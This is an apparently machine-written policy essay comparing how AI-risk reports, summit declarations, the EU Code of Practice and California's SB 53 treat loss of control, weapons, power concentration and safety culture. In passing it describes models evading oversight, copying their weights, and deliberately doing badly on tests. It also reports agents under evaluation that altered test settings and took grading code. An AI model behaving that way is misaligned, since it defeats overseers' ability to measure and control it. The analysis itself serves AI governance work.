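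They also explain why leaders who understand the danger might still go ahead. A government might accept a 10% chance of extinction if it thought restraint meant a 99% chance of losing a war. If two rivals both reason this way and their risks are independent, the chance of catastrophe is 19%, and neither has gained an advantage over the other.

The UK government comes closest to discussing AI control of military systems near the end of its section on loss of control. It notes that AI would need some control over, for example, "military or financial systems" to cause a catastrophe, but it doesn't explain how AI might gain control of a military system. The Declaration doesn't discuss the subject.

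In the introduction to the 2025 Report, Bengio writes that it leaves out lethal autonomous weapons because they are a use of narrow AI and are "covered in other fora". The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) gives the same reasons and adds that such weapons are a very small subset of the military uses of AI. That remark weakens the argument, because a forum on autonomous weapons might not discuss the other military uses.

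The exclusion of narrow AI does not cover everything in the *Overview* either. In its fictional story of an automated war, officers begin by giving an AI system their intelligence reports and asking for the most promising plan, a task that a general-purpose model could do. Bengio wrote in 2025 that the scope of future editions was undecided, so the 2026 Report could have taken up the subject, but it had a narrower scope.

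### Entrenched power and entrenched values

Dictators have always needed many people to watch and punish everyone else. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that AI could do much of this work, so that a very small group could rule without the cooperation of millions of officials. AI could also keep a regime going after its leader died, which is when many regimes have fallen. The researchers call this "top-down" misuse, as opposed to "bottom-up" misuse by terrorists and other citizens.

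A measure against one of these dangers can make the other worse. Letting only a few trusted people have the most capable models makes it harder for a terrorist to get one, but it gives those people more power over everyone else. The official texts discuss restricted access mostly as a protection against misuse. Readers who don't find entrenched power listed among the risks could easily overlook this drawback.

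The UK government warns that watermarks, which label content as AI-generated, might require new bodies to verify them, and that this could concentrate power further. But it doesn't consider the larger risk that a government might use AI to make its own rule permanent. In the 2025 Report, Bengio goes further and warns of "censorship and control" by governments as well as companies. The 2026 Report mentions concentration of power in a foreword, but otherwise comes closest to the topic in its box on tampering with models during development.

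The official documents give even less attention to the permanent entrenchment of values. This can happen without a dictator if people rely on AI systems that keep the moral views of the period in which they were trained. Hendrycks and colleagues ask readers to imagine that developers had trained advanced AI in the 1960s, when many people would have seen nothing wrong with the AI's prejudices. They argue that people today may also have moral blind spots, which AI could pass on to later generations.

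None of the official texts has a section on the *Overview*'s concern. The UK government describes a related mechanism in its discussion of bias, a "reinforcing loop" in which future models may learn from the biased output of earlier ones. It treats this as a problem of fairness in decisions about jobs, loans or healthcare. Over a century, the same loop would lead to something close to the *Overview*'s concern, but the government doesn't extend it that far.

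### Accidents and safety culture

Organisations can have accidents even without competitive pressure. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the space race had largely ended by the time the Challenger shuttle exploded in 1986, and that Chernobyl was a state project without foreign rivals. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a Soviet military laboratory because of poor maintenance and killed at least 66 people. AI companies have had smaller accidents. While tidying up code, researchers at OpenAI accidentally reversed the reward used to train a model, and overnight the model learned to produce hateful and sexually explicit text.

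A safety culture is an organisation's habit of treating safety as one of its goals and letting staff report problems without fear of punishment. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* proposes that AI companies appoint a chief risk officer, have an internal audit team that reports to the board, and assign at least 30% of their research scientists to safety.

The UK government mentions researchers who think the AI industry should learn from healthcare, aviation and nuclear engineering. It also says that a developer's security practices affect the chance that someone will steal its model. Both remarks appear under risk factors, and neither deals with how managers respond to a worried engineer. In the summary of the 2025 Report, Bengio lists three social obstacles to managing risk: the pace of progress, companies' reluctance to share information, and competition. A badly run company would be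 dangerous even if none of these obstacles existed.

*AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025), a critique of that edition, calls the edition's conclusions comprehensive but argues that reliability is not the same as safety. The critique comes from system safety, a branch of engineering that studies accidents as failures of a whole system, including the people who run it. An incident from the *Overview* illustrates the difference. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, the lights that showed the position of some valves were reliable, but a maintenance tag covered them, so the operators didn't notice that a critical valve was closed.

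The 2026 Report has more on organisations than the 2025 one did, but mainly as part of the remedy. The 2025 chapter on managing risk was titled "Technical approaches to risk management". The 2026 chapter is titled "Risk management" and has sections on institutional challenges and companies' practices. Bengio and colleagues also report that 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025. A framework describes what a company plans to do, but whether its staff would follow the plan as a launch date approached depends on the company's culture, which the report still does not list as a risk.

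### Counting "extinction", "existential" and "catastrophic"

If officials were steadily toning down the researchers' warnings, the strongest words should become rarer from one text to the next. The table shows how often three of these words appear. For the Reports, it covers only the opening pages, which are all that many ministers will read.

| Text | "Extinction" | "Existential" | "Catastrophic" |
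|---|---|---|---|
| UK paper, body | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| UK paper, notes | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Declaration (no notes) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2025 Report, forewords to introduction | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2026 Report, forewords and key developments | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the body of the UK paper, the government uses "catastrophic" only about loss of control, never about biological weapons. "Extinction" appears only in note 249, which quotes the experts' statement on the subject, while the sentence that the note supports uses the milder phrase "permanent and catastrophic". "Existential" appears twice, both times in the titles of other people's works. These counts depend on the exact word searched. A search for "catastrophe" would add six results from the notes, all from the title of one report on AI and the life sciences.

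The UK government's published text of the Declaration uses "catastrophic" once, to describe both deliberate and unintentional harm. That is a broader use than in the UK paper, which uses the word more often.

The 2025 Report, published that January with the support of 30 governments, names human extinction as a possible outcome in the main text of its section on loss of control. In October 2023, the British government had used the word "extinction" only in a note, and the governments at Bletchley had left it out altogether. Official language about AI risk therefore did not soften steadily.

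Who wrote each document explains the pattern better than when it was published. The British government's scientists defined existential risk as extinction or collapse in Annex A, which came out on the same day as the UK paper. Scientists also wrote the 2025 Report. Diplomats negotiated the text that avoids the word entirely. This is a small sample, and even the scientists kept all three words out of the opening pages in 2025. A minister who stops after the introduction will learn that some risks are severe, but not that extinction is one of the outcomes under discussion.

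### How much other lists leave out

Researchers' own lists are incomplete too. The MIT AI Risk Repository collects risks from published lists and sorts them into 23 "subdomains", such as misinformation or loss of privacy. ITPro's *MIT just launched a new database tracking the biggest AI risks* reports that the lists mentioned on average only 34% of the subdomains, or about eight. A quarter of the lists covered just a fifth of the subdomains, and the most comprehensive list covered 70%, or 16. The repository's *Repository Update* (2025) reports that the database has since added nine sources and about 200 categories, bringing it to more than 1,700 risks.

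The 34% indicates that texts in this field typically cover only some of the known risks, so a gap alone is weak evidence that anyone was trying to hide something. The figure can't be compared directly with the totals above, because those come from a different list and different rules.

The same group of researchers also studied laws and policies, starting with a pilot of more than 950 documents run with Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). According to CSET, they compared five language models' ratings of six documents with those of six human reviewers. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (2026) extended the work to more than 1,000 documents from a collection of laws, regulations and standards as it stood on 23 March 2026. A language model rated how well each document covered each risk.

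| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| Security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure | Risks from several AI agents interacting |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation |
| Loss of privacy | Centralisation of power |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

Power is thus neglected in legislation as well as in the official reports. The MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the project, suggests that lawmakers may prefer subjects that are already familiar or that they have the legal and technical tools to address. Privacy fits this explanation, because many countries had privacy laws long before ChatGPT.

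The method has serious limits. Most of the documents are US federal documents in English, and many are only proposals. The method was tested on only six documents but used to rate a thousand, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative was still systematically checking its reliability. The language model also tended to find coverage where a document merely used the vocabulary of governance, so the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map* warns readers to disregard the high score for "governance failure". The low scores, including the one for power, are probably more trustworthy than the high ones because the model tended to overstate coverage.

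### Mandate, evidence or politics

The official documents mostly attribute their gaps to a limited mandate. The UK government states that "there are many risks we omit" and says twice that it doesn't mean to play down the others. The Declaration refers five times to existing forums without naming one. The Reports cover only general-purpose AI, and the 2026 edition is further limited to emerging risks.

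This explains the omission of autonomous weapons well, and partly explains the omission of automated warfare. It doesn't explain the lack of attention to safety culture, because the conduct of the companies that build frontier AI is central to the subject. Mandates are also chosen by people. British officials decided what the summit would cover, and Bengio and colleagues chose to focus on emerging risks after consulting others, so the reasons for those choices still need explaining.

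Thin evidence is a good explanation for the gaps on goal drift and evolutionary pressures. Hendrycks and colleagues support their claims about evolutionary pressures mostly with analogies from biology and business, which are of little use in a report that summarises research. But weak evidence did not keep other topics out. The *Overview* calls the mechanisms behind rogue AI "more speculative" than the subjects of its earlier chapters, yet three of the four rogue AI topics have sections in both Reports. Safety culture has no entry, despite decades of evidence from other industries. Bengio also warns policymakers that waiting for conclusive evidence could leave society unprepared, so he could hardly defend an omission by saying the evidence was inconclusive.

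Many of the missing topics would embarrass one of the participants, which might be why they were left out. The governments that sent delegates to Bletchley have armies, and some of them restrict their citizens' freedom. The companies that reviewed the Reports might have objected to a chapter on their own safety culture. The Declaration, which needed the consent of both China and the United States, has by far the most gaps, but it is also by far the shortest of the four texts and would have had many gaps even without objections.

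This explanation is weaker for the Reports. They discuss reckless competition between companies and between states, which is embarrassing to both, and the 2025 edition mentions censorship by governments. If sponsors were removing whatever made them uncomfortable, they would presumably have removed these passages too. It is harder to rule out that the writers avoided some topics themselves, because a topic that nobody proposes leaves no record. Only the reviewers' unpublished comments would show whether anyone asked for a section on military escalation or safety culture.

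## Later laws and summit statements

The governments at Bletchley set no deadlines or fines, so the vagueness of "issues of control" mattered little in practice. When a law uses such a phrase, companies need to know which events it covers and how much they must do about them. Lawmakers in the European Union and California therefore had to settle both points, while diplomats at the next three summits could leave them open and turn to other topics.

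### The Declaration's phrase in the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", which the Act defines as large-scale risk from the most capable models. Recital 110, a paragraph of the Act's preamble, gives examples of such risk. It shares fourteen consecutive words with the UK government's published text of the Declaration.

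| | Declaration, November 2023 | Recital 110, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Lead-in | "Substantial risks may arise from" | "the need to pay attention to risks from" |
| Shared phrase | "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" | "potential intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" |
| Examples that follow | Cybersecurity, biotechnology, disinformation | Four kinds of weapons, cyberattacks, self-replicating models, bias and others |

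EU lawmakers credited the phrase to "international approaches" without naming the Declaration. It very likely came from the Declaration, though, because two groups of drafters would hardly choose the same fourteen words independently, and the EU had joined the Declaration while still negotiating the Act.

The lawmakers had other sources too. They mention radiological and nuclear weapons, models that copy themselves or train other models, and a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city", none of which is in the Declaration. Much of the wording matches the code of conduct for AI developers that the G7 published two days before the Bletchley summit, as part of its Hiroshima AI Process.

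A recital helps courts interpret a law but imposes no duties. The duties depend on the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires "a significant impact on the Union market", but the Act gives no figure for how large that impact must be.

### Four risks that developers must always assess

To help companies meet these duties, independent experts drafted a voluntary code, which was published on 10 July 2025. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), companies that sign the code can show that they comply with the Act by following it, while others have to prove compliance another way. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not among the signatories. The EU's AI Office can enforce the Act's rules on new models from August 2026 and on models already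 on the market from August 2027, according to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*, a notice on the website of AICEP, Portugal's trade agency.

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) names four "specified systemic risks" that companies must always assess, as CSET also explains. Bengio chaired one of the Code's working groups, and Daniel Privitera, the 2025 Report's lead writer, was a vice-chair. Even so, the Code does not use the Report's three categories.

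| Specified risk | What it covers | Nearest wording in the Declaration | Category in the 2025 Report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents with such weapons or materials | "biotechnology" | Malicious use |
| Loss of control | People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | "unintended issues of control" | Malfunction |
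| Cyber offence | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | "cybersecurity" | Malicious use |
| Harmful manipulation | Enabling the strategic distortion of what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do | "disinformation" | Malicious use |

Each of the four risks has a counterpart in the Declaration's paragraph on frontier AI. Their legal name is "systemic risks", but none of them comes from the Report's chapter on systemic risks.

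The Code's definition of loss of control is easier to meet than the one in the 2025 Report, which requires that there be no clear path to regaining control. Under the Code, it is enough that people cannot *reliably* shut a model down. Irreversibility is only one of several characteristics a company considers when judging whether a risk is systemic.

Samwald and colleagues also list possible causes of loss of control, including deception, self-replication and "power-seeking behaviour". Power-seeking, the route Carlsmith had analysed, had disappeared from the draft Declaration in October 2023, but it returned in the Code, which companies use to show that they obey the law. The word "values" also returned, as the Code covers misalignment with human intent *or* values. But all the listed causes concern what a model does, so passive loss of control is still missing.

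The procedure is the same for each of the four risks. The company must:

1. write scenarios in which its model could cause the harm;
2. test the model with the best available methods, and estimate how probable and how severe the harm is;
3. divide the risk into measurable tiers, based mainly on the model's capabilities, with at least one tier that the model has not reached;
4. decide, with a safety margin, whether the risk is acceptable, and if it is not, add safeguards or restrict or withdraw the model, then assess it again;
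5. send the AI Office a report that justifies the decision, normally by the time the model goes on the market;
6. watch for problems after release and report serious incidents.

For other systemic risks, a company may use different criteria if tiers do not suit them. For these four, it must use tiers.

Suppose a company sets three tiers for loss of control, based on how often a model copies itself out of a test environment: below 1% of attempts, 1% to 20%, and above 20% (the figures are invented). A new model succeeds 15% of the time, which places it in the second tier. The company must explain which safeguards that tier requires and why they are sufficient. It must also allow for errors in the test. The true rate might be above 20% if the model detected the test and deliberately did badly, a behaviour that Samwald and colleagues include in their definition of deception.

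The weakness of this system is that each company chooses its own tiers and decides what is acceptable. A rival could set the same threshold at 50%. The AI Office can compare the two companies' reasons, but the Code contains no common figure to hold them to.

Companies must also look for systemic risks beyond the four. They have to consider examples such as privacy, the environment, concentration of power and "non-human welfare". *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* has a similar category, harms to non-humans, which includes developing AI that can suffer. Developing such AI is close to Bostrom's mind crime, but Samwald and colleagues do not specify whether "non-human welfare" covers AI systems or only animals.

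The Code also covers safety culture, which the earlier official texts had neglected. Companies promise to promote "a healthy risk culture", whose signs include anonymous surveys in which staff are comfortable raising concerns, and no retaliation against employees who report a danger to the authorities. A large company can meet a related requirement by appointing a risk officer who does not also run research, and an audit chief who reports to the board. Hendrycks and colleagues had proposed similar posts in 2023, but banks have had them for decades, so the Code's drafters may not have taken the idea from that group.

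Competition between developers, however, still rarely appears. Samwald and colleagues list 37 possible sources of systemic risk, from hacking skills to weak oversight, but not a race between companies. They call the list non-exhaustive.

### Seoul, Paris and New Delhi

The most specific summit text was a statement by ministers from 27 countries and the EU, issued in Seoul in May 2024. It appears in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), along with a shorter declaration by the leaders of ten countries and the EU, which names no particular danger. The ministers recognised that a model could pose severe risks by helping "non-state actors" to make or use chemical or biological weapons. They also recognised such risks in a model with the ability or tendency to "evade human oversight, including through safeguard circumvention, manipulation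 and deception", or to replicate and adapt without human approval. They wrote of preventing "misuse or misalignment", where the Bletchley Declaration had referred to "issues of control". They did not list cyberattacks among the severe risks, although cybersecurity had been a special concern at Bletchley.

Of the 28 countries that agreed the Declaration in 2023, 25 joined the ministers' statement six months later, so most of the governments behind "issues of control" were willing to be specific by then. Brazil, China and Ireland did not join. MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024) notes that China attended the ministers' meetings but was not part of the agreement. This is weak evidence for the suspicion that China had preferred vaguer language at Bletchley, because a government can stay out of a statement for many reasons. The ministers could also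 draw on the Interim Report, published that month.

The countries planned to work out thresholds above which a risk would count as severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris. The UK government said this was the first time countries had agreed to develop shared thresholds.

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul ministers, 2024 | Paris, 2025 | New Delhi, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
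| Countries | 28 and the EU | 27 and the EU | 58, the EU and the African Union | 87, the EU and a UN agricultural fund |
| Weapons | "biotechnology" | Help with chemical or biological weapons | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Control | "issues of control" | Evading oversight, deception, replication | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Strongest word for the harm | "catastrophic" | "severe" | None | None |
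| Thresholds | None | Proposals planned | None | None |

The February 2025 Paris statement has no thresholds. In the text that the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published, the participants praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits and "note the voluntary commitments launched there". The only danger they single out as a risk is to "information integrity".

The Paris statement covers five of the six subjects in the 2025 Report's chapter on systemic risks, but mostly as aims: reducing digital divides, avoiding market concentration, improving working conditions, making AI sustainable and protecting intellectual property. It includes almost nothing from the Report's other two categories. Five months later, the Code included most of those two categories but almost nothing on systemic risks.

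The list of supporters had also changed. China signed in Paris, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused (Business Standard, 2025). Digital Watch's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) includes a note that the text covers only civil uses of AI, "in line with the approach of previous Summits". This limit helps explain why military escalation is missing from all of these texts.

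The participants in Paris also repeated their commitment to start the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI. The 2026 Report is meant to complement the panel's work.

By February 2026, the words "risk" and "safety" had disappeared from the summit statement. The *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) has a short section on "Secure and Trusted AI", which recognises the importance of security and of voluntary measures led by industry. One clause resembles a sentence in the Bletchley Declaration, where governments called it "especially urgent" to deepen their understanding of "these potential risks". The New Delhi clause reads "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important". If the drafters adapted the earlier sentence, they replaced "risks" with "security aspects" and "especially urgent" with "important".

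The wording on security was in place before the delegates arrived. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that officials sent to EU countries on 10 February, has the same paragraph on security. If anyone removed stronger language, they did so before this draft, but there may never have been any.

This decline may be partly due to the growing number of signatories, since each additional government can object to the text. The United States, China, Russia and Iran all endorsed the New Delhi text, and they seem unlikely to agree on much about dangerous AI. But the text became far more specific between Bletchley and Seoul, while the number of signatories hardly changed. The hosts' choice of subject probably mattered at least as much. Britain held a "Safety" summit, France an "Action" summit and India an "Impact" summit.

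The 2026 Report came out in the same month as the New Delhi summit and described many more experiments on AI systems that evade oversight than the previous year's report, so new evidence does not explain the decline. The ministers in Seoul had welcomed the Interim Report by name, but neither the Paris nor the New Delhi text mentions its successors.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California's legislators took up the subject after the summits dropped it. SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025 (reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenues above $500 million.

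In their findings, the legislators express concern about catastrophic risks "from both malicious uses and malfunctions", and give hacking, biological attacks and loss of control as examples. Malicious uses and malfunctions are two of the Report's three categories. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for the members who considered the bill, cites the 2025 Report for all three categories and summarises the entries under each. It also quotes a textbook by Hendrycks on persuasive AI and repeats Bengio's remark linking the experts' statement on extinction to loss of control. Of the official texts discussed here, this analysis shows most clearly how the Report's categories reached lawmakers, though the law itself does not cite the Report.

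The legislators left the third category, systemic risks, out of both the findings and the definition of catastrophic risk. The committee's analysis has a paragraph on these risks, including the power of a few large companies.

A catastrophic risk under SB 53 is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a developer's model will contribute materially to one of two outcomes. Either more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property worth more than $1 billion is damaged or lost. The harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

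- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carries out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person had done it;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Harm from information that people can easily find elsewhere does not count, and neither does lawful activity by the federal government.

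The thresholds let people settle cases that they could argue over indefinitely under the Declaration.

| Invented case | Under the Declaration | Large enough for SB 53's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| A model evades its developer's control and shuts down hospitals, and 60 patients die | An issue of control, arguably catastrophic | Yes |
| The same, but 40 die, nobody else is hurt and the damage is $900 million | An issue of control, arguably catastrophic | No |
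| Three models escape in unconnected incidents, and each causes 30 deaths | An issue of control, arguably catastrophic | No, because no single incident passes 50 |
| A state agency slowly becomes dependent on a program that nobody can replace | Unclear | No, because there is no incident |

The last two cases show the drawback of this clarity. A threshold of 50 per incident excludes harm that builds up over time, including job losses, passive loss of control and most of what the Report calls systemic risk.

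The figures also define only how bad the harm must be, not how likely. If a model had a one in 10,000 chance of killing 60 people, a court would still have to decide whether the risk was "material". The number of people is not a scientific finding. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave it as 100 in an analysis of an earlier version of the bill.

"Catastrophic" does not mean the same thing in all of these documents. Sotala's threshold for a catastrophe was ten million deaths, about 200,000 times the figure of 50 in SB 53. A bad rail accident can kill more than 50 people, so the term in the law covers both an accident of that size and the end of humanity. The lower threshold is sensible for a law about publishing plans and reporting incidents, because officials who heard only about disasters on Sotala's scale would never receive a report in time to learn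 from it.

SB 53 addresses evasion of control in two more places. It requires large developers to explain how they manage the risk that a model will get around oversight while the company is using it internally. It also requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. These incidents include a loss of control that causes death or injury. They also include a model deceiving its developer to subvert the developer's controls, even if nobody is hurt, provided that the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk and happens outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

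The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026, by agents that OpenAI was testing, would be a good test of these rules. The Code asks for a first report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, even if nobody is injured, and such breaches include cyberattacks and models copying out their own weights. Under SB 53, a break-in that injured nobody and did less than $1 billion of damage would be reportable only if it counted as deception of the developer. OpenAI could point out that the attack happened during an evaluation. A regulator could answer that the evaluation tested hacking rather than deception, and that agents which changed its settings and took its private grading code were subverting OpenAI's own controls. They would be arguing about the meaning of a few specific words in the law, while the Declaration's wording is less specific.

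California could be this specific partly because its legislature needed only a majority, not the unanimous consent a summit requires. The state's Senate had passed an earlier version by 37 votes to none. But legislators also negotiated, mainly with opponents in industry. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, they dropped independent audits, cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and limited some kinds of incident to those that cause actual harm. The remaining requirements are mostly about disclosure. A company that signs the EU's Code promises not to proceed with a model whose risks it finds unacceptable, whereas SB 53 requires a company only to publish its approach, follow it and report on the results.

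Interest in loss of control extends beyond California and the EU. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the research group Apollo Research, point out that a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal also addresses it.

### The proposed Manchester Compact

Human control returned to summit diplomacy as a proposal when the UK Prime Minister's Office published *We need to draw a line in the sand* on 30 November 2026. In it, Andy Burnham called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, and warned that AI might soon be able to improve itself without human direction. Britain holds the G20 presidency in 2027 and wants to use it to negotiate a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks, and beneficial uses of AI.

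Burnham's wording is broader than the Declaration's in one useful way, because it promises that humans will keep control. A government would break that promise by handing its decisions to software, even if the software worked perfectly. The Compact could therefore cover passive loss of control again.

Companies already have legal duties on two of the Compact's subjects. The Code and SB 53 both require them to disclose incidents, and the Code also provides for outside evaluators. Britain has no comparable law. According to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026), Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill.

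The G20 includes the United States, China, Russia and India, and decides by consensus, so its negotiators will face the same pressure to use vague wording as those at Bletchley. They will also have to decide how to tell when humans have lost control. The Code's test is whether people can reliably direct, modify and shut down a model. SB 53 gives figures for the resulting harm but has no test of control itself.
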